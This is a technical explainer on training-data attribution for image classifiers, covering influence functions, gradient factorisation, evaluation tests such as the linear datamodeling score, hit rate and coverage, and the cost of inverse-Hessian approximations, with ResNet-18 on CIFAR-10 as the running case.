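# The computational cost and coarseness of example-based explanations of classifier predictions

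## What it means to explain a prediction by training examples

An example-based explanation is a short list of training examples offered as the reason for one prediction of a machine-learning model. Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, labels a photograph "frog". An example-based explanation might show five photographs from the classifier's training data, whereas a feature-based explanation would mark the pixels that mattered. People use such lists of examples to judge whether a prediction rests on sensible precedent and to find faults in the data, such as wrong labels. Research on these explanations goes by several names, including data attribution and influence analysis. Researchers often complain that methods that trace a prediction through the model's parameters take a lot of time or memory, and that less demanding methods can return much the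 same photographs for every frog.

Sarvmaili, Sajjad and Wu (2024), in *Data-Centric Prediction Explanation via Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, define the task as a function that takes a trained classifier, its training set and a test input, and returns the k training examples that most strongly support the classifier's prediction for that input. In practice, a method gives every training example an attribution score for the test input, and the k highest-scoring examples form the explanation. A new input has no known true label, so Sarvmaili and colleagues use the predicted class instead, as do Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*. The examples therefore explain the classifier's prediction whether or not it is correct.

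### Removal and similarity

"Support" is a loose word, and researchers have given it two quite different meanings.

One kind of explanation is counterfactual and describes how a prediction would change if a given example were removed from the training set. The direct way to measure this is to retrain without the example and compare the predictions. Doing this for every example takes one training run per example. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) add in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that determining a single example's exact effect on a multilayer network can be NP-complete in the worst case, which means no fast algorithm is known. The effect also depends on the architecture, the rest of the data and the random seed. Most methods therefore estimate it. The best-known estimate, influence functions, uses derivatives of the loss and needs no retraining.

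Scoring training examples by the effect of removing them can understate the influence of near-duplicates, as Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. If the training set holds two near-copies of the same frog image, deleting either one is likely to change nothing because the other remains, so both score close to zero even though the pair may have determined the prediction. The paper's own method, TracIn, instead adds up how much each example lowered the error on the test input during training. More recently, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, still use removal but score a set of examples by how much more uncertain the model becomes about the test input without them.

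The other meaning is similarity, where the explanation lists training examples that the model treats as similar to the input. Hanawa and colleagues paraphrase such an explanation as a model calling an image a cat because "similar images I saw in the past were also cat". Two nearly identical training examples cause no trouble here, since both score high. But a high similarity doesn't show that training on the example changed anything. Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues (2024) observe in *DualXDA* that similarity also doesn't depend on the class in question. The same list would come back for "why frog?" and for "why did cat get a tenth of the probability?"

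Neither meaning is the only correct one. Some researchers do not claim that their scores approximate retraining, and judge them by how useful they are for tasks such as finding wrong labels. But a list of similar training images is not enough to conclude that those images caused the prediction.

### From probabilities to gradients

Calculus shows how the two meanings relate. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes a vector of numbers called activations. The vector that enters the last layer is the input's latent representation, h. The last layer multiplies h by a weight matrix W, which has one row per class, to produce a raw score for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and sum to one.

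Classifiers are usually trained to minimize the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class. A probability of 0.7 gives a loss of about 0.36, and a probability of 0.05 gives about 3.0. The per-example gradient is the list of derivatives of one example's loss with respect to each of the network's parameters, and it describes how that loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, with one entry for each pair of parameters, and it describes how the gradient of that loss changes as the parameters change. Influence functions use the Hessian to calculate how far the parameters would shift if an example were removed from the training set.

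Take a case with three classes. The network gives probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the true class is class 1, so the label as a vector is (1, 0, 0). The loss equals the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated raw scores, minus the raw score of class 1. Differentiating by each raw score in turn gives the probabilities minus the label:

(0.7, 0.2, 0.1) − (1, 0, 0) = (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1)

This vector is the residual, r. Its signs show that raising the raw score for class 1 would reduce the loss and that raising the score for either of the other two classes would increase it. Each raw score is a weighted sum of the entries of h, so the derivative for the weight joining latent entry j to class k is r_k times h_j. The last-layer gradient therefore depends only on the residual and the latent vector. With a toy latent vector h = (2, 1), its rows are (−0.6, −0.3), (0.4, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.1).

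Now take a second example with residual r′ and latent vector h′. The dot product of the two last-layer gradients multiplies matching entries and adds them up. Every term has the form r_k h_j r′_k h′_j, so the sum splits into two factors:

gradient · gradient′ = (r · r′)(h · h′)

*Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) derives this factorisation for softmax classifiers. The paper writes the loss without its minus sign, so its residual is the label minus the probabilities, but the two sign changes cancel in the product. Garima and colleagues prove the same factorisation for any fully connected layer. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies it to language models, using the product of residual and latent terms to approximate, with little computation, how strongly one token, or piece of text, affects another during training.

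Gradient descent moves the parameters a small distance against the gradient of a training example. To a first approximation, this step lowers the loss on the test input by the step size times the dot product of the two gradients. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the step therefore helps on the test input if the dot product is positive and hurts if it is negative.

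Let the worked case be the test input, with class 1 as its predicted class, and compare it with four invented training examples.

| Training example | Probabilities | Label | Residual | r · r′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned almost perfectly | (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) | 1 | (−0.01, 0.005, 0.005) | 0.0045 |
| Learned less well | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 1 | (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.19 |
| From another class | (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | 2 | (0.2, −0.3, 0.1) | −0.11 |
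| Probably mislabelled | (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) | 1 | (−0.95, 0.9, 0.05) | 0.47 |

The mislabelled example has a residual factor about a hundred times that of the example learned almost perfectly, so the well-learned example would need a latent dot product with the test input about a hundred times as large to outrank it. The training image that most resembles the test input can therefore rank below one that the network fits poorly. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026) prove in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* that influence contains the training residual as a factor (one residual per class in the softmax case). A training example that the model fits exactly therefore has zero influence, even though a similarity method could rank it first.

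Cosine similarity removes the effect of size by dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. *Select or Project?* (2026) uses it because one large gradient could otherwise dominate the scores. It would reverse the order in the table, because the residual of the well-learned example has a cosine of 0.98 with that of the test input, compared with 0.96 for the mislabelled one.

### Two links between training data and a prediction

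Methods differ in what they use to connect a training example with a test input. Some use the model's parameters. Training on an example changes the parameters, which in turn affect the prediction, and these methods estimate the combined effect by comparing per-example gradients, with or without the Hessian. Others compare latent representations, the vectors to which the network maps the two inputs. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also uses latent representations, but gives each training example its own weight as well. Sarvmaili and colleagues instead use a Stein kernel to compare derivatives with respect to the input.

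Methods that work through a model's parameters overlap with methods that compare latent representations. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) shows that influence functions, representer points and TracIn all split into a similarity term and terms for how the loss responds to the model's output. In the last layer, the similarity term of a plain gradient comparison is h · h′, the dot product of the two examples' latent representations. A parameter-based method restricted to that layer therefore compares latent representations and weights the result by the residuals.

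That restriction is very common. Yeh and colleagues note that implementations for large networks often make it without saying so, because gradients over all parameters are too big to handle. They also think it does harm, because many training examples share the features that reach the last layer, so their scores are large and of opposite sign, cancel one another and discriminate poorly. However, *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) proves that including weights with high cancellation can improve the estimates, so cancellation is an unreliable guide to choosing a layer.

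### The running case and the parts of the cost

ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, is a convenient example for making the figures concrete when trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset. Both Sarvmaili and colleagues and Yolcu and colleagues ran experiments with this model and dataset. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels in colour, spread evenly over ten classes. The original ResNet-18 was designed for much larger images. *First-Passage Approach to Optimizing Perturbations for Improved Training of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes the usual adaptation, which shrinks the first layer's filters from 7 to 3 pixels across, moves them one pixel at a time instead of two, and drops the pooling step that follows. The last layer has 512 inputs and 10 outputs, and therefore 5,120 weights, in line with the operation count for this layer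 in *PASCAL* (2025), a paper on converting such networks to another type.

Explaining predictions by training examples requires preparation, query time and storage, which Yolcu and colleagues measure separately. Preparation is done once and involves computing gradients or latent vectors for the whole training set, or fitting a surrogate, a simpler model that replaces part of the network. Query time is the time the method takes, for each test input, to compute the input's gradient or latent vector and compare it with 50,000 others. Storage is the size of the cache, which holds whatever the method keeps for each training example between queries.

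At four bytes per number, a cache of full gradients for the running case takes 11 million × 50,000 × 4 bytes, or 2.2 terabytes. Last-layer gradients need about 1 gigabyte. Storing each one as two factors, with 10 residual entries and 512 latent entries, reduces this to roughly 104 megabytes without changing any scores, and cuts each comparison from 5,120 multiplications to 523. Without a cache, every query has to recompute 50,000 gradients. Sarvmaili and colleagues rated whole-model explanation of this network impractical on a machine with one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, both for influence functions and for a version of TracIn that uses only the final parameters.

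A single total running time doesn't show how the time is divided between preparation and queries, and which matters more depends on the user. An engineer who wants to understand ten odd predictions can wait for slow queries but may not want a long preparation. A service that must explain every prediction within a second needs fast queries, even if preparation takes longer.

### What "coarse" can mean

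Critics of example-based explanations often call them coarse, and the word covers several separate faults.

The usual criticism of example-based explanations is that they are class-level, meaning nearly the same for all test inputs predicted to be in one class. Sarvmaili and colleagues repeat this criticism of representer points, and in their own tests the training examples listed by the older methods often depended on the predicted class and little else. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of frogs. If a method lists the same five for every picture predicted to be a frog, they show what the classifier's frogs look like but not why it classified a particular picture as one. An instance-level explanation would reflect what is particular to the picture.

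A method can also return the same few outliers for inputs of every class. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, used influence functions on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 to collect the five highest-scoring training examples for each of 10,000 test inputs. Only 4,869 different training examples filled the 50,000 places in these lists. The network gave them a mean probability of just 0.511, which marks many of them as hard or mislabelled. This low probability points to outliers, whereas the low count alone could also come from a method that favoured about 490 examples in each class. Dividing each score by a measure of the example's overall effect on the model raised the count to 26,430 and the mean probability to 0.928.

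Yolcu and colleagues criticize many methods for giving non-negligible scores to a large portion of the training set. If thousands of images each contribute a little, a list of the top five may be specific to the test input but account for only a small fraction of the total weight.

Even when a few training examples account for most of the attribution, each example is scored as a whole. A training photograph of a frog on a leaf may score high because of the frog's outline, the frog's colour or the leaf, but its single attribution score doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Someone checking whether the classifier has learned to recognise leaves would need that distinction.

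## How to test whether an explanation is specific and faithful

Most people judge an example-based explanation by whether its images look like the test input. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) accept this as a sanity check but call it subjective and often unreliable, because visual similarity between two images doesn't fully capture how one affects the model's behaviour on the other. Researchers have therefore devised quantitative tests. Most of these measure something narrower than their names imply, and methods that don't use the model at all can score highly on some of them. A score means little without knowing how randomly chosen examples would score on the same test.

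Hanawa and colleagues distinguish faithful explanations, which reflect how the model reached its prediction, from plausible ones, which convince the user. Other tests check whether the scores are useful for a task or whether the explanation is specific to the test input.

### Retraining without one example

The most literal test of faithfulness is to do the retraining whose effect removal-based methods only estimate. Hammoudeh and Lowd define the leave-one-out effect of an example as a difference between two losses:

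effect = (test loss after training without the example) − (test loss after training on everything)

A positive effect means that the example helped. The tester then checks whether a method's attribution scores rank the training examples in the same order as their measured effects. Random scores have an expected correlation of zero with the measured effects. For CIFAR-10, measuring every effect once takes 50,001 training runs.

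Random variation between training runs greatly increases the computation required. Two runs on identical data end with different losses because the starting parameters and the order of the data differ. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the number of runs needed to estimate one example's effect with a standard deviation of σ grows as 1/σ². Suppose that the random seed shifts the test loss by a standard deviation of 0.1, and that deleting one frog from the training data shifts it by 0.001 on average. To measure that shift with a standard error of 0.0005, the tester needs 80,000 runs with the frog and 80,000 without it.

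Feldman and Zhang, whose method Hammoudeh and Lowd describe, train each model on a random 70% of the data. They compare the average loss of the models trained on an example with that of the models that weren't, so every training run can be used to assess every example. They used 4,000 models for CIFAR-10. The result describes the training procedure on average, not the particular network that a user wants explained.

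A method that passes can predict the effect of deleting a single training image. That isn't always what a user wants to know, because deleting one of several near-copies has little effect while the others remain.

### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS) to test predictions about many deletions at once. The tester draws m random subsets S₁, …, S_m of the training set, often half of it each, and trains a model on each subset. For one test input, f(S) is the output of the model trained on S, and g(S) is the sum of the attribution scores of the examples in S. Then

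LDS = ρ( f(S₁), …, f(S_m) ; g(S₁), …, g(S_m) )

where ρ is the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if the two lists put the subsets in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. If a method ranks four subsets 1, 2, 3, 4 and the retrained models rank them 2, 1, 3, 4, the LDS is 0.8. The tester averages this over many test inputs. Random scores average zero, although with 50 subsets a single test input can easily reach 0.14 in either direction by chance.

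Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) describes a common practice of averaging several runs per subset, for example five, to reduce noise. With 100 subsets, five runs each means 500 runs on 25,000 images, which takes about as much computation as 250 full trainings. The same models can be reused for every method and every test input, and Vary and colleagues have published the outputs of 12,000 such runs for a smaller network, ResNet-9, on CIFAR-10.

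Noise that remains after averaging pulls the score towards zero. Let λ be the variance in the output caused by the random seed, divided by the variance caused by the choice of subset. With R runs per subset, Vary and colleagues show that the measured correlation is the true one multiplied by

1 / √(1 + λ/R)

The formula is exact for ordinary (Pearson) correlation, and the rank version behaves almost identically in their experiments. The median λ on CIFAR-10 was 3.43, so changing the seed moved the output more than changing which half of the data the network was trained on. At that λ, a method with a true correlation of 0.5 would score about 0.24 with one run per subset, 0.39 with five and 0.46 with twenty. Using more subsets doesn't remove this bias, so LDS values from papers that used different numbers of runs per subset aren't directly comparable.

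Using few subsets adds a smaller bias. By the formula that Vary and colleagues use, if the true rank correlation were 0.3, the measured correlation would average about 0.24 with four subsets and 0.294 with fifty. Both biases can be estimated and removed. With two runs per subset, Vary and colleagues' correction reproduced the usual five-run score with between a half and a fifth as many retrainings.

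*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) avoids the noise by fixing every source of randomness, so that the same data always produce the same network. Its LDS measures how well a method predicts the result of one particular run, whereas the averaged version measures how well it predicts the result of a typical run, so a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

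Near-duplicates get more credit under the LDS than under leave-one-out. Suppose that the output rises by one point whenever at least one of two near-copies is in the training set. In random halves of the data, one copy is missing about half the time, so adding the other raises the output by 0.5 points on average. The LDS therefore favours a score near 0.5 for each copy, whereas leave-one-out gives each a score of zero. But summing the 0.5 scores wrongly predicts that the output will fall by half a point when one copy is removed and the other remains, when it wouldn't change. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out more generally that models with different joint effects can have identical individual scores, so evaluating those scores alone can't distinguish the models.

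A more important weakness here is that the LDS hardly tests the list the user sees. Chen and colleagues show that if the effects of deletion add up, the correlation over random subsets equals the correlation between the estimated and true scores over the whole training set. For example, a training set might contain 49,995 images whose true scores scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and five whose true score is 10. A method that gets the 49,995 exactly right but gives the five a score of zero would still have a correlation of 0.995, even though its explanation would omit all five of the most important images. Such omissions lower the LDS more if the true effects are concentrated in a few examples.

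A more direct check, used in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025), is to remove the top-ranked examples and retrain. The baseline is to remove the same number of random examples. Each test input has its own list, so it needs its own retraining, and given the noise on CIFAR-10, removing only five images will usually have no detectable effect. Yolcu and colleagues instead rank the training examples by their average absolute score over all test inputs and remove at least 10% of the data. They can then use one retrained model for every test input, but this tests the pooled ranking rather than any individual explanation.

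### Randomising the model

Another test of faithfulness, which takes much less computation, checks whether the explanation depends on the model at all. Hanawa and colleagues adapt it from work on pixel-based explanations. The tester ranks the training set for a test input using the trained network, ranks it again using a network of the same design with random parameters, and computes the rank correlation between the two rankings. The explanation method passes if the correlation is near zero. Ranking by distance in pixel space fails with a correlation of exactly 1, because it doesn't use the network.

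Random scores also pass the test, since two random orders are unrelated. So does a method that uses only the labels, such as one that puts the 5,000 training images of the predicted class first and otherwise orders the images at random. If the tester keeps the predicted class fixed, the same tenth of the images ranks highest both times, which gives a correlation of about 0.27. Hanawa and colleagues failed metrics whose correlation exceeded 0.7 on some datasets, so this method would have passed. Failing the test can rule a method out, but passing shows only that the ranking changes when the parameters do, not that it changes for the right reason.

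Beating a random baseline is not enough to show that an explanation is specific and faithful. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* found that attribution scores computed from untrained networks beat a random baseline in one of its evaluations. A careful tester would therefore repeat any evaluation with an untrained network and credit the trained network only with its improvement over the untrained one.

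### Matching the class and the subclass

Hanawa and colleagues designed two tests of plausibility. One, the identical class test, checks whether the highest-scoring training example belongs to the class that the model predicted. The reasoning is that users who read "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog" will stop trusting the model, even when its prediction is right. Yolcu and colleagues instead measure the share of the top five examples that belong to the predicted class. Random choice scores 0.10 on CIFAR-10.

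This test can't detect class-level explanations. A method that returns the same five frogs for every image classified as a frog gets a perfect score. The test can also give a faithful explanation a low score, because a wrong prediction may really have come from a training image of another class. Sarvmaili and colleagues treat a mismatch between the example's class and the predicted class as a useful warning that the prediction is uncertain.

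The identical subclass test is harder. The tester merges the original classes into a few large ones, trains a new network on the merged labels, and checks whether the top example comes from the same original class as the test input. If cats and frogs are both labeled "animal", a frog is a poor reason for calling a picture of a cat an animal. Some users might accept the frog because both animals have eyes, but Hanawa and colleagues argue that one can't expect every user to group animals the same way. They merged the ten classes into two at random, so no method would benefit from matching a particular taxonomy, and counted only correct predictions.

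When each merged class contains five original classes, choosing examples at random from the whole training set scores 0.10, and choosing them from the predicted merged class scores 0.20. Yolcu and colleagues merge dissimilar classes in pairs, which raises the score for random choice within the predicted merged class to 0.50, so the two versions of the test need different baselines.

Passing the test shows that the method picks up distinctions that the labels don't contain, provided the network makes those distinctions, which Hanawa and colleagues checked for the models they used. The test also uses a different network from the one the user wants explained. Explanations that pass can still be coarse within each original class. For example, a method that always shows the same five images for each original class passes perfectly while using only 50 of the 50,000 training images.

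### Finding wrong labels and shortcuts

People also test attribution scores on practical tasks, such as finding wrong labels. The tester changes some training labels at random, retrains the network, and computes each example's self-influence, which is the score it receives when it is also the test input. A mislabelled example doesn't fit the pattern of its supposed class, so the network has to memorise it, and its self-influence should be high. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* reports the probability that a random mislabelled example outscores a random clean one. Yolcu and colleagues measure how quickly a person checking examples from the highest self-influence down would find the wrong labels, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Random scores get 0.5 on both measures.

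A high score here is good evidence that a method finds wrong labels, but not that it explains predictions. In a plain comparison of last-layer gradients, self-influence is the squared length of the residual times the squared length of the latent vector. In the earlier three-class example, the squared residual is 1.7 for the probably mislabelled image and 0.00015 for the one learned almost perfectly, a ratio of more than 11,000. Sorting the training set by loss would find the same image without relating any training example to another.

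Cosine similarity gives every example a self-influence of exactly 1, as Yolcu and colleagues point out, so the self-influence test cannot evaluate cosine methods. The test may also be impractical for methods with slow queries, because it needs one query per training example. Yolcu and colleagues estimated that one algorithm for influence functions would have needed roughly a year for a ResNet-50 network trained on animal photographs. Park and colleagues caution more generally that the results of such tests may depend too much on the particular task.

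The shortcut test checks more directly whether an explanation identifies the cause of a prediction, because the tester knows that cause. Yolcu and colleagues add a small box or a frame to some training images of one class and retrain the network, so that it learns to associate the mark with that class. They add the same mark to images of other classes and keep those that the network now assigns to the marked class. For these inputs, a faithful explanation method should rank the marked training images highest. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the marked images rank above the unmarked ones.

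With random scores, this area is about equal to the share of marked images in the training set, which is 0.01 for 500 marked frogs in 50,000 images. A method that lists all frogs first, in random order, gets about 0.10. A high score shows that the method can find a planted cause, but not that it used the network to find it, because a conspicuous frame may be easy to match from the pixels alone. A method that always ranks the marked frogs first, whatever the input, would also score high. Also testing unmarked frogs would catch this, since marked images shouldn't dominate their explanations.

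### Hit rate and coverage

None of these tests looks directly at whether two different frogs get two different explanations. Sarvmaili and colleagues propose two measures for this.

The hit rate is how often an explanation includes the original training image when the test input is a slightly altered copy of it. Sarvmaili and colleagues made 30 copies of each of more than 10,000 training images per dataset, either adding faint noise or flipping the image horizontally. Choosing three of 50,000 images at random gives a hit rate of 0.00006, and choosing three at random from the right class gives 0.0006. A fixed list of three images per class does no better, so a high hit rate rules out explanations that depend only on the class.

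Testing whether a method can match a noisy copy of an image to its original doesn't rule out methods that ignore the model. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. If the noise has 1% of the standard deviation σ of the pixel values, the noisy copy lies about 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.55σ from its original, whereas two unrelated images lie about √2 × √3,072 ≈ 78σ apart. A nearest-neighbour search in pixel space should therefore pass almost perfectly. Flipping the image instead is a better test because it removes most of the pixel similarity, but a pixel search that also checks mirror images would still pass. Many networks are also trained on randomly flipped images, so the flipped copy may not be a new input for them.

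Sarvmaili and colleagues regard the original image as the undisputed best explanation of its copy. This is true if explanations are judged by similarity, but not if they are judged by the effect of removing an image from the training data. A method that correctly estimates that effect could rank a poorly fitted image above a well-learned original, and the test would count this as a miss.

Coverage measures how varied the explanations are across a test set. With n test inputs and k examples in each explanation,

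coverage = (number of distinct training examples returned) / (n × k)

A fixed list of three images for each of the ten classes gives 30 distinct images. Over 1,000 test inputs, 3,000 images are shown, so the coverage is 30/3,000, or 0.01.

A method can get high coverage by picking images at random. If it picks 3 of 50,000 images for each of 1,000 test inputs, a given image is left out of one list with probability 1 − 3/50,000 and out of all of them with probability (1 − 3/50,000)^1,000, or about 0.942. The expected number of distinct images is therefore 50,000 × 0.058, or about 2,912 out of a possible 3,000, which gives an expected coverage of 0.97. Variety is also not always desirable, since two very similar frogs should have similar explanations.

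Coverage also depends on the size of the test. A training set contains only N examples, so coverage can't exceed N/(nk) once nk is larger than N. On CIFAR-10, this limit is 0.056 for 300,000 test inputs with three examples each. Repeats are common even when nk is no larger than N. With 10,000 test inputs and five examples each, random choice gives a coverage of only 0.63. A coverage of 0.6 would therefore be close to random in this test but low in the smaller one, so a reported coverage should come with the random figure for the same N, n and k.

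### Which tests to combine

The weaknesses matter less if the tests fail in different ways. The table applies four of the tests to selection rules that take only the predicted class from the network. It assumes CIFAR-10, lists of three examples, 1,000 test inputs spread evenly over the predicted classes, and a predicted class that stays fixed when the tester randomises the network.

| Selection rule | Identical class | Coverage | Hit rate (noise) | Rank correlation after randomising |
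|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, whole training set | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.00006 | about 0 |
| Random, predicted class | 1 | 0.97 | 0.0006 | about 0.27 |
| Fixed list for each class | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 1 |
| Nearest in pixels, predicted class | 1 | depends on the data | close to 1 | 1 |

Random choice within the predicted class gets a perfect class score and a coverage of 0.97 without using the picture itself, so those two tests are inadequate even together. It fails the hit rate test. Pixel neighbours pass that test but fail model randomisation. Coverage, hit rate and model randomisation should therefore be used together, preferably with flipped copies as well as noisy ones. None of the three requires retraining, so a user can run them on the actual network before committing more computation. The subclass test requires one more training run and is worth adding if the classes are broad.

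Those tests are enough for someone who wants relevant precedents from the training data, but not enough to show that the examples caused the prediction. Neighbours in the trained network's latent space could pass all of them even if training on those neighbours had made no difference. Showing causation requires retraining. The LDS, reported with the number of runs per subset, tests the scores as a whole, and retraining without the top-ranked examples tests the explanation itself. A user who mainly wants to find wrong labels or shortcuts should test for that directly, but a good result isn't evidence about the explanations.

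## Influence functions and the cost of the inverse Hessian

Influence functions estimate, without retraining, the effect of removing a training example. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s and 1980s to study linear models on small datasets. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to neural networks. One of the older studies it cites had 24 examples and 10 parameters, whereas ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters. Most of the difficulty in using the influence formula comes from one of its factors, the inverse of the Hessian.

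### Deriving the score

Let θ be the parameters that minimise the average training loss R over n examples. Now give one example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises R + εL(z) instead, and let Δ be the resulting shift in the parameters. At the new minimum the gradient is zero:

0 = ∇R(θ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ + Δ)

For a small shift, each gradient changes by its matrix of second derivatives times Δ. Writing H for the Hessian of R gives

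0 ≈ ∇R(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) + (H + ε∇²L(z, θ))Δ

The first term is zero because θ was already a minimum. The product of ε and Δ is much smaller than the other terms, so Koh and Liang drop it. Solving for the shift leaves

Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

Removing an example amounts to giving it an extra weight of −1/n. Multiplying the resulting shift by the gradient of the test loss gives the estimated change in that loss:

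score = (1/n) × (test gradient)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (training gradient)

As with the leave-one-out effect, a positive score means that the example helped.

The mean of 1, 2 and 6 gives a simple check of the formula. With a loss of ½(θ − z)², the best θ is the mean, 3. The gradient for the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3 and the Hessian is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 6 will move the mean by (1/3) × (−3) = −1. The mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the true shift is −1.5. The entire error comes from the dropped term. Removing the 6 also removes a third of the curvature, and dividing the predicted shift by the remaining 2/3 gives −1.5. With 50,000 numbers, the error would be only 0.002% of the true shift.

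Without H⁻¹, the score would be the dot product of two gradients. H⁻¹ divides each direction's contribution to that product by the curvature in that direction. If two gradients agree equally in a direction with curvature 10 and in one with curvature 0.1, both directions add the same amount to the dot product, but the flatter one adds 100 times as much to the influence. High curvature means that moving the parameters in that direction would raise the loss on many other training examples, so features that the whole class shares count for less.

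Leaving out the inverse Hessian can make the explanations coarser. Koh and Liang trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and scored how much each training image helped or harmed its prediction for a picture of a 7. Every 7 in the training set appeared helpful and every 1 harmful until they included the inverse Hessian, which showed that many of the harmful images were 7s. In another experiment they retrained only the top layer of a large image network to separate dogs from fish, and some of the training images that most helped it recognise a fish were pictures of dogs.

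### The size of the matrix

For a model with p parameters and n training examples, forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of np² + p³ operations. In the running case, p is 11 million, so the Hessian has about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ entries and fills some 484 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Inverting it takes roughly 1.3 × 10²¹ operations, or about four years at 10¹³ operations per second.

The exact calculation is easy when restricted to the last layer. That layer has 5,120 weights, so its Hessian has 26.2 million entries and fits in about 105 megabytes. The rest of this section mainly covers methods for whole networks.

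Multiplying the inverse Hessian by the test gradient once, then taking the dot product of the result with each of the 50,000 training gradients, is much faster than multiplying the inverse Hessian by every training gradient. This reduces 50,000 multiplications by the inverse Hessian to one per test input. The training gradients must still be cached or recomputed.

### Solving for one test input at a time

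The score requires the product of H⁻¹ and a vector, not H⁻¹ itself. Iterative methods find that product using only Hessian-vector products. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v, so one could approximate it by computing the gradient at two nearby points along v and dividing the difference by the distance between them. Automatic differentiation computes Hv exactly in time comparable to computing an ordinary gradient. For ResNet-18, v and Hv each take up 44 megabytes.

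The conjugate gradient method treats the inversion as a minimisation problem. If all curvatures are positive, the vector t that minimises ½tᵀHt − vᵀt is H⁻¹v. For example, if the Hessian has curvatures 2 and 0.5 along its two axes and v = (1, 1), the answer is (0.5, 2). Starting from zero, the first step reaches (0.8, 0.8) and the second reaches the exact answer. In general, an exact solution needs up to p steps, but far fewer can give a good approximation. Each step uses the Hessian of the whole training set and so requires a full pass over the 50,000 images.

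Koh and Liang found it faster to use LiSSA (the Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm), which estimates the Hessian from a few random examples at each step. It starts with r₀ = v and repeats

rⱼ = v + (I − αH)rⱼ₋₁

where I is the identity matrix and α is a scaling factor small enough to keep the recursion from diverging. The estimate of H⁻¹v is αrⱼ. In the same two-dimensional example with α = 0.5 and the exact Hessian, the steep direction is right from the start, at 0.5. The flat direction reaches 1.16 after two steps and 1.92 after ten, on its way to 2.

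LiSSA therefore converges most slowly in the flat directions, which the inverse Hessian weights most heavily. If a direction has a thousandth of the largest curvature and α is as large as this simple example allows, the estimate is still 37% too small after 1,000 steps and 5% too small after 3,000. Negative curvature, which is common in neural networks, makes the recursion diverge. Users prevent this by adding a positive constant λ, called damping, to every curvature. Damping also shortens the calculation, but it reduces the extra weight on flat directions.

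For a linear classifier of handwritten digits with 7,840 parameters, Koh and Liang got accurate results by averaging ten runs of 5,000 steps, with one image per step. Larger networks usually need a batch of images at each step, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) notes that LiSSA often needs thousands of steps. On CIFAR-10, 5,000 steps with batches of 128 would process 640,000 images for a single test input, or about 13 passes over the training set. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that neither LiSSA nor conjugate gradients gave usable estimates in a practical time in its experiments.

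### Approximating the Hessian once

Other methods build a reusable approximation of the Hessian. Arnoldi iteration starts with a random vector, multiplies it by the Hessian, removes the part that lies along the earlier vectors, and repeats. After a few hundred products, the vectors span a small space that contains good approximations to the directions of greatest curvature. The user keeps, say, 100 of these directions and describes every gradient by its components along them.

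For ResNet-18, those 100 directions take up 4.4 gigabytes, while the reduced gradients of all 50,000 training images take up only 20 megabytes. Each query then needs one new gradient, its projection onto the 100 directions, and 50,000 short dot products. However, the projection keeps the directions of greatest curvature, where the inverse Hessian is smallest, and the score omits anything that two images share only in the flat directions.

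EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps all the directions in parameter space but assumes the curvature has a simple structure. It replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is computed as if the network's outputs were linear in its parameters and, for the usual losses, has no negative curvature. It then ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own, much smaller matrix.

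The main saving comes from factoring the matrix for each layer. As in the last-layer gradient above, each entry of a layer's gradient is the product of an input activation hⱼ and an output derivative rₖ. Each entry of the layer's matrix is therefore an average, over the training data, of a product of two activations and two output derivatives. The older method K-FAC replaces this average of products with a product of averages:

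average(hⱼhₗrₖrₘ) ≈ average(hⱼhₗ) × average(rₖrₘ)

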